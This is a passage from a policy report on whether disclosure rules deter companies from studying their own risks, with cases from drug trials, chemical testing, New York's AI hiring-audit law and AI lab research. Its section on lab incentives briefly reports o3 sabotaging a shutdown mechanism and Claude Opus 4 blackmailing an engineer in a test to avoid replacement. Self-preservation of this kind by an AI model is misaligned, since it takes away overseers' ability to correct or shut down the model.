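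In 2017 the FDA began applying a clearer and broader version of the rule. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues studied its effect on phase 2 trials, which give the first real indication of whether a drug works. The share of trials whose results appeared within two years rose more for unsuccessful trials, from 60% to 75%, than for successful ones, from 85% to 92%.

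Research also slowed down after the change. The median length of a phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. Among cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites dropped from about eight to fewer than four.

Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting for each other. If two companies have similar drugs and the first must publish its results, the second can avoid paying for a trial that would have failed. Each would rather go second, and the more reliably companies publish results, the more each gains by waiting. Rising costs or new ways of running trials could also have made trials longer, but one pattern in the data points more specifically to waiting. Companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished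 but not yet reported results, and this happened only after the 2017 change.

AI labs could wait for each other to run studies too. Drug companies learned mainly from drugs that worked the same way as their own. The leading chatbots are fairly similar, so labs could learn about the others from a study of dependence on one of them. If every lab's researchers could publish, each lab might prefer to let a rival pay for the study and get the bad press. The economic models of a single company deciding whether to test leave this problem out.

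The 2007 and 2017 studies don't show whether companies avoided trials because they feared what the public would learn about their own products. Both mainly measure how many trials companies ran and how quickly, so a drop in research on a drug's side effects could easily go unnoticed. The UK made registering drug trials a legal duty in April 2026, according to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*, but that is too recent to have produced any evidence.

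### Why companies can't skip approval trials

A drug company can't sell a product without testing it, which is probably the main reason disclosure rules haven't caused drug research to collapse. Unlike the companies in most of the economic models, a drug company that skips the study has no sales from the product, so testing is worthwhile even with a fairly high chance of bad publicity.

The requirement ensures that companies run a trial and that the regulator sees the results, but doctors may still never hear of them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the medical literature. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 3 were published as disappointing results, 22 were unpublished, and 11 were published as if the results were favourable. A right to publish would have helped most with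 these last 33 trials, and it would hardly have stopped companies from running them, since they needed the trials for approval.

The protection has limits even before approval. A company can drop a drug if it doesn't like the drug's prospects, and Cunningham's figures suggest it can also take its time. It also chooses much of its trials' design, so it may meet the regulator's demands without looking hard for a particular side effect.

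After approval, the company has much more freedom. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) reports that the FDA asked for further studies of 73% of the new drugs it approved from 1998 to 2003. But the agency negotiated those studies with the manufacturers, and many other studies, such as trials of a drug for a new disease, were optional.

In a well-known case, Merck chose not to run a trial designed to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx damaged the heart. Its executives considered the trial in 2000, the New York Times reported in 2004. According to a slide for their meeting, there was "no compelling marketing need" for it and the implied message was unfavourable. Merck decided to collect data on the heart from other trials instead. In 2004 one of these, a test of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon, found that the drug roughly doubled the risk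 of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. No rule would have made Merck publish the results of the trial it rejected, and Meta was in the same position when it stopped Project Mercury.

Dahm and colleagues modelled optional studies of this kind and found the same trade-off as Polinsky and Shavell, with companies running fewer trials if all trials and results are public. They also distinguished two rules that people often combine: a compulsory register that lists every trial when it starts, and a database where companies can choose to post results. In their model, a compulsory register on its own doesn't reveal what companies found, and it discourages trials because a listed trial with no posted result looks like a failure.

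The voluntary database works best, as long as doctors are suspicious enough of silence to push companies into running more trials. If doctors can't work out which trials a company has probably run, the database loses this advantage, and society has to choose between more trials and better information about fewer of them. Buyers in experiments often fail to hold silence against a seller, so it would be risky to rely on chatbot users to be suspicious when AI labs stay silent.

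### Chemicals that nobody had to test

US law treated industrial chemicals differently from drugs. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about any information that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it didn't require them to look for such information. To order a test, the EPA generally had to show that existing data were inadequate and that either the chemical might be dangerous or many people would be exposed to it. By 1989 the EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals.

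*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that these rules made ignorance the rational choice for a manufacturer. A company that reported a worrying result could expect demands for more tests and perhaps restrictions on sales, while one that had never tested for risks had nothing to report and the EPA was unlikely to intervene.

Wagner thought the courts made this worse. A person who develops cancer decades after handling a chemical has to prove that the chemical probably caused it, which takes scientific research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victim will usually have no case. By the 1990s, testing a chemical for cancer risk cost $2 million to $4 million, so a company that ran the test would be paying to create evidence against itself. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024)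 found that companies were still escaping liability by controlling the research.

The figures fit her argument. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated how much was known about different kinds of chemicals:

| Type of chemical | At least a partial assessment of health risks possible | No toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 36% | 25% |
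| Pesticides and their ingredients | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 16% | 56% |
| Other chemicals, over 1 million pounds a year | 11% | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 12% | 76% |

(Wagner's text gives a much wider gap, with partial assessments possible for 92% of drugs and about 10% of unregulated chemicals. The 92% seems to count only drugs for which a minimum of data already existed.)

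Companies had studied drugs and pesticides, which they generally had to test before selling, far more than ordinary industrial chemicals. As the last two rows show, manufacturers had tested the chemicals they made in the largest quantities no more often than the rest. If they had been testing out of concern for the public, they would probably have started with those chemicals.

This is still a comparison between different kinds of products. People swallow drugs and food additives, so there are other reasons to study them more closely than an industrial solvent. The table strongly suggests that companies test more when they must, but it can't show that the duty to report risks reduced testing. That would require knowing how much manufacturers would have tested without the duty, which may have been very little, because the tests were expensive and customers rarely asked for them.

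The imbalance lasted for decades. *Chemical Regulation*, a 2005 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the law still made the EPA responsible for obtaining data, which was slow and costly. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

### The EPA's amnesty

Manufacturers had some unfavorable research in their files. In February 1991 the EPA offered them a one-time chance to search their records and hand over studies they should have reported earlier. According to EPA (1991), companies had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from looking through old studies. The agency insisted that its rules had always been clear, but it set fixed penalties for each late study and capped the total at $1 million per company. In April it allowed companies with many records to ask for more time.

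The companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports. They had kept many of these in their archives for years, even though the law required them to disclose the results.

Hiding research and avoiding it were probably both common, and the amnesty could reveal only the hidden research. The ten thousand documents seem to contradict Wagner, since companies that had chosen ignorance would have had nothing to send. But a company can study the chemicals it worries about, hide the results and leave its other products untested. Ten thousand documents are also few for nearly 50,000 unregulated chemicals, especially as one chemical can be the subject of many studies.

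The large number of studies submitted is also not proof that lower penalties prompted companies to report them. The offer had a deadline, and companies that ignored it risked the full penalties later, so they may have responded to the threat as much as to the discount. Their complaint about high fines was self-interested too, but it is plausible. A lawyer who searches the archive and finds an unreported study turns a forgotten problem into a known violation. Heavy penalties for past failures to report can therefore make a company afraid to read its own files, even when the research in them is already complete.

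## What did employers do when New York City made them publish AI bias audits?

US chemical manufacturers had to report worrying test results but seldom had to run the tests. New York City tried to make companies that use AI in hiring do both. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools must pay for an annual audit of whether the tools are biased and post the results, good or bad.

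### The rule

The law applies to software that helps an employer assess job applicants or people up for promotion. An independent auditor must examine how candidates of different sexes and races fare. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the company that built the tool doesn't have to audit it, and the employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

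The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 men and 40 women to the next stage. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

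Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 complies by publishing it, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could then use that number as evidence of discrimination.

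A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would have to audit it, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

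### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, is the best-known study of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators from Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

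The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants. Some audits were very hard to find. When the researchers emailed the employers afterwards, two employers supplied reports that the search had missed.

In a longer search that took hundreds of hours, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) had collected 44 reports by early November 2024, some covering several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had posted one. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

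### What a missing audit means

About 95% of the employers had no posted audit, but outsiders can't tell how many of them broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, or may use one and believe that the law doesn't cover it. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have a finished audit that it has decided not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers don't know how many employers the law covers, so they can count only the ones that comply.

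Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City. That protected New York applicants from the software, but the company didn't have to publish anything about how it treated applicants elsewhere. A lab could similarly respond to a publication right by running its sensitive studies in a country where the right didn't apply.

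One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool. Others told applicants that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt an employer from the law.

Companies had worked to keep the definition loose before the law took effect. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Several of the auditors thought the law was too open to interpretation, and one said the definition "creates huge loopholes".

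### Audits that employers paid for and didn't post

Some employers commissioned an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues had clients who did this, even though the law covered the audited tools. Another employer posted an audit and then took it down. Other people had saved a copy, which showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer when the researchers asked about it, and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

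The audits that Wright and colleagues could find contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors said in the interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. This difference is what we would expect if employers published the good results and hid the bad ones.

The larger collection makes this less clear. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of published audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures can be reconciled, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 in each, so the nine low ratios could have been spread over most of the reports. With that many comparisons, a fair tool will sometimes produce a low ratio by chance, especially for a small group. Still, about half of the audits in the larger collection were published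 with a number that a lawyer could quote, so employers evidently don't hide every awkward result. Nobody knows how many they do hide, because there is no list of the audits that stayed private.

An employer can also post an audit that reveals very little. Of the published audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example the tool also assessed 20 people whose sex the employer didn't know. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share would be 28%.

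Some employers had never collected data on their applicants' sex or ethnicity. One auditor described clients who didn't record it because the subject was sensitive, and who then argued that their tool couldn't be biased. Another auditor had a client that assumed half of its applicants were women. Whether or not these clients were trying to avoid an adverse finding, an audit couldn't reliably measure bias without the missing data.

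According to the interviews, some clients gave the auditor as little data as they could at first, but provided full access once the early results suggested a problem. They may have hoped that better data would clear them, but the bad result still made them more willing to investigate.

### Enforcement

DCWP can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, but it waited for complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of DCWP, told the City Council that the agency had received few complaints and preferred an "education-first approach". *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) says that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources to make up for this.

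In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the right agency. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

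The law firm DLA Piper advised employers to consider having outside lawyers check their existing audits under legal privilege. Lawyers who handle cyberattacks give similar advice.

DCWP became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By the autumn he was also talking about AI, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the agency had gained money, staff and a research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.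 But law firms have a commercial interest in warning about enforcement, and the city doesn't appear to have announced any penalties under Local Law 144.

### Why so few employers posted audits

Four explanations fit the low numbers: employers feared discrimination suits, the penalties were too weak, the scope was too vague, or employers didn't use the tools. They are hard to tell apart because most of the evidence is an absence of audits, which any of the four would produce.

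Many employers probably don't use automated scoring in hiring, but nobody has measured how many. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications. This software often includes automated scoring, but a recruiter may ignore the score or use the software only as a filing system. The 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them may have meant that they had no scoring tool or that theirs was exempt.

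The best evidence that fear played a part is that some employers bought audits and didn't post them. The cost of an audit can't explain this, because they had already paid. If the auditors were right that the law covered these employers' tools, it also can't be explained by the law's vague scope or by employers not using such tools. Weak penalties made it safe to keep the results private but gave employers no reason to do so. An employer with nothing to fear from an audit would normally post it, if only to avoid a fine. But employers may have feared bad press as much as lawsuits, and this evidence comes from a few auditors describing unnamed clients.

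An employer that violated Local Law 144 once a day for a year could owe 365 × $1,500, or $547,500. But if the chance of being fined in a given year is 1%, the expected cost is under $5,500. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination suit can cost far more than the maximum fine, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to keep a bad audit private. Some cases cost less, such as the first US government settlement over biased hiring software, which was for $365,000 in 2023. The law also gave employers no legal protection for their audit results, unlike the US rules that shield some of the tests lenders run on themselves.

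Stricter enforcement would help distinguish between these explanations. If DCWP starts fining employers and many more of them publish audits while the definition stays the same, weak penalties were a large part of the problem. If employers instead announce that their tools are exempt, the definition matters more.

### Who decides what a publication right covers

New York required employers to get a bias audit depending on how their recruiters used a score, which outsiders couldn't see. An employer could therefore avoid the audit, its publication and any dispute over either by deciding that the law didn't apply. Drug companies had to run trials because a regulator could see which drugs they wanted to sell.

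A publication right would have the same weakness if it covered "risk research" and the lab decided what counted. The manager in the dependence example could approve the study as product analytics or quality testing, and nobody would then have a right to publish the results. Outsiders who saw no papers from that lab would face null compliance again, unable to tell whether its researchers had found nothing, had chosen not to publish, or had done work that the lab classified as something else.

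Wright and colleagues recommend covering any hiring system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An equivalent publication right would define coverage by a study's findings, regardless of which team runs the study or what the lab calls it. Someone other than the lab would also have to settle disputes about borderline cases.

New York's experience is an imperfect guide to AI labs, because the law applies to companies that use AI tools, and most of these companies lease the tools and know little about how they work. The law also requires the company to publish, while a publication right would let a researcher decide. That should make it harder for a lab to get away with a self-serving definition of what the right covers. A rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool scored her, let alone how much the score counted, but a researcher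 who has spent six months on a study knows what it was about and could challenge the lab's label if the right gave her somewhere to do it.

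## What reasons do AI labs have to study their risks anyway?

Most employers that New York's law covers lease their hiring software, so an audit may reveal a fault they can't repair. AI labs can repair what they build, so they have more reason to look for faults, especially those that would drive customers away. Customers will abandon an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing software) if it deletes their files, but they may go on paying for a chatbot that makes some of them lonelier.

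### Faults that customers notice

Many of the problems safety researchers look for are also product defects. An agent that takes extra computing power to run tasks nobody asked for worries people who fear losing control of AI, and also runs up the customer's bill. A lab would want to know about that even if every result became public, because its customers would soon find out anyway.

Companies considering buying AI may also want to see test results. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), an article about Anthropic's safety reports, argues that hiding problems found before release will breed mistrust and slow AI adoption. This is a journalist's prediction, but it seems plausible for products that businesses connect to their own files and payment systems.

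Customers give labs much less reason to study catastrophic risks, because catastrophes would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Labs need another reason to test for those risks.

One reason is that labs use the results to make release decisions. The leading labs have published rules that require them to add safeguards before releasing a model if tests produce certain results. Goldman reports that Anthropic's tests led it to launch Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. A lab can still rush the tests, however. According to Fortune, OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

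Outsiders also find many faults without the lab's help, because anyone who can use a model can test it. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. A lab that avoids looking for such behaviour may still learn of it later from someone else's report.

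This changes the results of the earlier numerical example, where bad publicity reduces the value of a study by 0.035 times the chance that a bad result comes out. Suppose outsiders would expose 70% of an agent's faults whether or not the lab looked for them. If the lab does its own study and its researchers publish half of the bad results that would otherwise have stayed private, the chance rises to 85%. The study adds only 15 percentage points, so the added publicity reduces its value by about 0.005. Now suppose outsiders could learn nothing about dependence without the lab's data, and researchers again publish half of the bad results. The dependence study then adds 50 percentage points, which reduces its value by about 0.018.

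Each study costs 0.03 to run and is worth 0.045 to the lab before counting the effect of publicity. If the right to publish is used equally often for both, publicity reduces the value of the study of the agent to about 0.040, so the lab still runs it. It reduces the value of the dependence study to about 0.027, which is less than the study costs, so the lab drops it.

### The reaction to Claude Opus 4

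The best-known argument that labs suffer for being open concerns the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a 120-page system card with the model, and one test in it made headlines around the world.

Anthropic's testers had placed the model in a fictional company and given it access to company emails indicating that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer kept it running. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice but to accept its replacement or manipulate someone.

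News outlets ran headlines saying that the model would scheme and deceive. People on social media were also angry about the tests in which it reported its users to the authorities, and some said the results made them distrust the model and Anthropic. Goldman thought this backlash could easily lead other companies to reveal less.

But her examples of secrecy came before the backlash. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and didn't publish its safety report until weeks later. An expert on AI governance called the report "meager" and "worrisome". In April OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a "frontier" model and didn't need one. The reaction to Claude can't have caused either decision. More likely, both companies were in a hurry or saw little benefit in publishing.

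It is also unclear how much of the anger was about Anthropic's openness. Some critics objected to software that reports its owner, and thought Anthropic was presenting the whistleblowing as a virtue, though the system card had listed the behavior among the model's "more concerning extremes". Still, this wouldn't reassure a manager at another lab, since Anthropic could have avoided the argument by leaving the results out.

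Anthropic followed up in June 2025 with a larger study that put 16 models from several companies into similar scenarios and found that its rivals' models resorted to blackmail too. That was a sensible response to bad press, because it showed that the problem wasn't peculiar to Claude. The headlines didn't ruin the company, which by October 2026 was preparing to sell shares to the public (Olson, 2026, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*).

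Anthropic may be an unusual case, though. Before the launch, its product lead Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to pressure other labs, in what it calls a "race to the top". A lab that markets itself as careful gains some credit from a frightening result, because the result shows that it was looking for risks, while a lab without that reputation gets only the bad publicity.

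### What researchers give up in order to publish

Many scientists value publishing for its own sake and for their careers, which economists call a "taste for science". If the taste is strong enough, a company that lets its researchers publish can pay them less or hire better ones.

Scientists' willingness to accept lower pay in exchange for permission to publish is hard to see in ordinary wage data, because companies that allow publication may also employ the best scientists, who earn more anyway. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, using biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several offers at once. Offers that gave a biologist more freedom to do science came with lower pay, and he estimated that permission to publish reduced the salary by roughly a quarter. The pattern also held among offers from employers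 other than universities. It appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, as one would expect if the more open employers also recruit abler people.

A discount of that size would save an employer $100,000 a year on a $400,000 salary. The figure may not apply to AI, where labs compete for a small number of people with very large pay packages. But DeepMind had difficulty keeping researchers after it tightened its publication rules, which also suggests that researchers value being able to publish, so a publication right might well help a lab recruit.

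Labs may still not offer the right on their own. The biologists gave up money to publish ordinary science, which builds a career. A lab could let its researchers publish hundreds of technical papers, block the three that make its product look dangerous, and still save most of that money. People who took the job to study harm wouldn't accept lower pay on those terms, but a lab that wants to avoid such studies won't mind losing them.

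*Contracting over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models how a company and a researcher bargain over disclosure. The researcher wants to publish, and the company worries that publishing will help its competitors. They can keep the discovery secret, patent it, publish it, or both patent and publish it. A patent stops competitors from copying the invention, so the company loses less by letting the researcher write about it. Gans and colleagues therefore expect stronger patent protection to make companies more open.

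A patent stops competitors from copying a published invention, but nothing similar protects a company that publishes an adverse finding, because plaintiffs can quote a study without permission. If a researcher would give up $100,000 a year for the freedom to publish, and the lab's lawyers think one paper could add $10 million to a settlement, free bargaining will leave the paper unpublished and the researcher on full pay. An enforceable right to publish matters in exactly those cases where the lab has more to lose from publication than the researcher would give up for it.

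A veto can also reduce the amount of research by driving researchers away, even if no study is rejected. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly to publish more freely, and the economist Tom Cunningham left its economic research team for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo. The researchers who care most about awkward questions are the most likely to leave, and those who remain may propose fewer studies of them. A publication right would discourage managers from approving such studies, but it would also keep more people at the lab who want to do them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

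### OpenAI's research on jobs

Cunningham's old team is the best place to look for both effects because its research continued after the complaints. When he left in September 2025, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Wired's sources, as cited by eWeek.

The team's place in the company partly supports that complaint. Fortune reported that when Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its economists under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known for limiting political damage for Bill Clinton.

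In April 2026, though, OpenAI published a study that an advocacy arm might have preferred to withhold. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorted more than 900 occupations by whether AI could do the work, whether a person would still have to be involved, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to keep people employed. It placed 18% of US jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term and found that employment may decline in another 24%. OpenAI counts about 148 million jobs across the occupations studied, so the two groups contain roughly 27 million and 36 million jobs.

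The figures are rough, because OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 model to estimate how much each occupation needs a person and how demand would respond to lower prices. The study also warns that they aren't forecasts of job losses. OpenAI published them even though a journalist or senator could still quote them against the company.

OpenAI softened the study's message for a wider audience. Its summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), filed under "Global Affairs", says the 24% are likely to "reorganize rather than disappear". It adds that some activities may need less labour, but only the full study states plainly that employment in these jobs may fall. Meta similarly softened the message of its 2020 election studies.

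OpenAI has continued this research. In October 2026 the company released data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity, described in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Outside researchers can match these data to other economic indicators and may reach conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. In November OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of how demand for freelancers is changing.

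So OpenAI continued to publish economic research, and some of the findings were unwelcome. The researchers who left may still have been right about 2025, since the company could have become more open because their complaints embarrassed it, or it could be publishing only its milder findings. A list of the papers OpenAI rejected would settle the matter, but only the company has that list.

### What the lawsuits punish

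Research on jobs can embarrass a lab, but a bookkeeper can't easily sue OpenAI over AI reducing the demand for bookkeepers. Research on users' mental health carries more legal risk. After two juries found against Meta in March 2026, Vanian (2026) observed in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in researchers who study how AI affects people and publish the results. The companies now had to ask whether it was in their interest to fund such work or suppress it.

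Eberly, in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, describes a worry among researchers that labs may concentrate on technical questions about their models and neglect how the products affect people, especially children. A lab could neglect these effects while spending more on safety every year.

AI labs may be easier to sue than Meta was. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. According to Olson, legal experts say it doesn't cover chatbots, which write their own answers, so labs could face ordinary claims for negligence and defective products.

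By March 2026, OpenAI faced more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*). Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. According to PBS, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of ignoring repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

In June, a group of states led by New York and California also opened an investigation into OpenAI. New York's attorney general demanded documents on how the company keeps users engaged and how it deals with children and older people (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October,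 soon after Meta's settlement. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable people to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

One private lawsuit shows why a manager might fear an internal study. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, says ChatGPT drew him into delusions that damaged his finances and reputation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be addictive and sycophantic (inclined to flatter) while knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis. His lawyers have to prove what the company knew, and a company study that found this harm would be their best evidence.

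But the same complaint accuses OpenAI of deliberately cutting safety testing short. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* (2026), a law firm's account of seven cases against OpenAI, says the company compressed months of tests on GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google. It cites an admission by OpenAI's own safety staff that the process was "squeezed". These are allegations, but they show that a lab can be sued for testing too little as well as for what it knew.

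The lawsuits probably encourage labs to do more testing before a release, because a thorough record is a lab's best defense against the claim that it rushed. They encourage open-ended research less. A plaintiff can easily argue that a lab should have spent more than a week testing a new model, but it is harder to argue that the lab should have followed several thousand users for six months to see whether they lost touch with their friends.

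As lawsuits accumulate, they may give labs more reason to study their risks. In 2023 a lab could plausibly say that nobody had thought about chatbot dependence. Now that nine states and many families have gone to court over harm to users, a lab that still hasn't looked will have trouble presenting its ignorance as innocent. But lawsuits also make a finished study more dangerous to the lab, and the manager who has to approve the study this month faces that danger immediately, while the suspicion caused by not having a study may take years to affect anyone.

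Large penalties also take a long time to arrive. Olson points out that a product can change the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards were good enough. An executive may expect to have left by then, which weakens both the fear of a damaging study and the fear of having done none.

A lab that cancelled its research would also still have plenty of other evidence in its files, as Meta would have. Some of that evidence has nothing to do with safety studies. For example, Florida's complaint quotes a 2017 note in which OpenAI's leaders considered whether to "just flip to a for-profit", according to PPC Land.

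No lab is known to have cut its research on users because of the Meta verdicts, though a lab that did so probably wouldn't announce it. Dupré reports that OpenAI and Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, added parental controls after people sued them, and that OpenAI assembled a panel of health experts. These changes are only weak evidence that the lawsuits led to more research, because a panel can advise a company without collecting any data.

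### Which studies a lab could drop

The table sorts research by how much a lab gains from the results and how easily they could hurt the lab. The entries are rough judgements based on the incentives described above.

| Subject of the research | Why the lab wants to know | Could outsiders find out? | Main cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that make mistakes or ignore instructions | Customers leave if it isn't fixed | Often | Lost sales |
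| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Release decisions depend on it | Partly | New regulation, delayed release |
| Deception and sabotage by the model | Release decisions, and trust in agents | Partly | Alarming headlines |
| Dependence and mental health | Safer product, but a fix may reduce use | Poorly, without user data | Lawsuits |
| Persuasion and political influence | Little commercial value | Yes, by experiment | Political pressure |
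| Effects on jobs | Influence on policy | Partly | Political pressure |

Labs are relatively unlikely to avoid studying the first three subjects, because they need the results to sell or release their products. The last three are easier to drop. Research on dependence and mental health is the only subject where all the reasons for dropping it apply: the lab gains little from the research, outsiders can't do it instead, and people are already suing over the harm.

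Knowing about a risk and doing nothing also looks worst when the risk is dependence. Suppose a study finds that using a chatbot for ten fewer minutes a day would protect its heaviest users. The lab can make the change and lose some usage and revenue, or it can leave the chatbot alone and have a record showing that it knew. A manager can avoid this choice by never commissioning the study. Fixing an agent that deletes files creates no such conflict, because everyone wants it fixed.

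Yet OpenAI has published research of this kind. In March 2025 it released a study with the MIT Media Lab in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot, and they socialised less with other people. The participants chose how much to use it, so the study couldn't show that the chatbot caused their loneliness. Still, it is similar to the hypothetical dependence study at the start of this report, and OpenAI approved it and published an awkward result even though no publication right required it to.

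However, OpenAI published the study a few months before families began suing it over users' suicides and delusions. Its lawyers would presumably worry more about such a draft today. A better test would be whether the company runs a longer study of the same question now, and there is no public evidence that it has.

The safer half of the table also has exceptions. GPT-4.1 came out without a system card and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was late, although labs routinely test models of this kind. Both companies fell short on publication, but neither case shows that the company skipped the tests. As with drug approval trials, a publication right could do a lot of good in such cases at little risk.

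### Calling safety research something else

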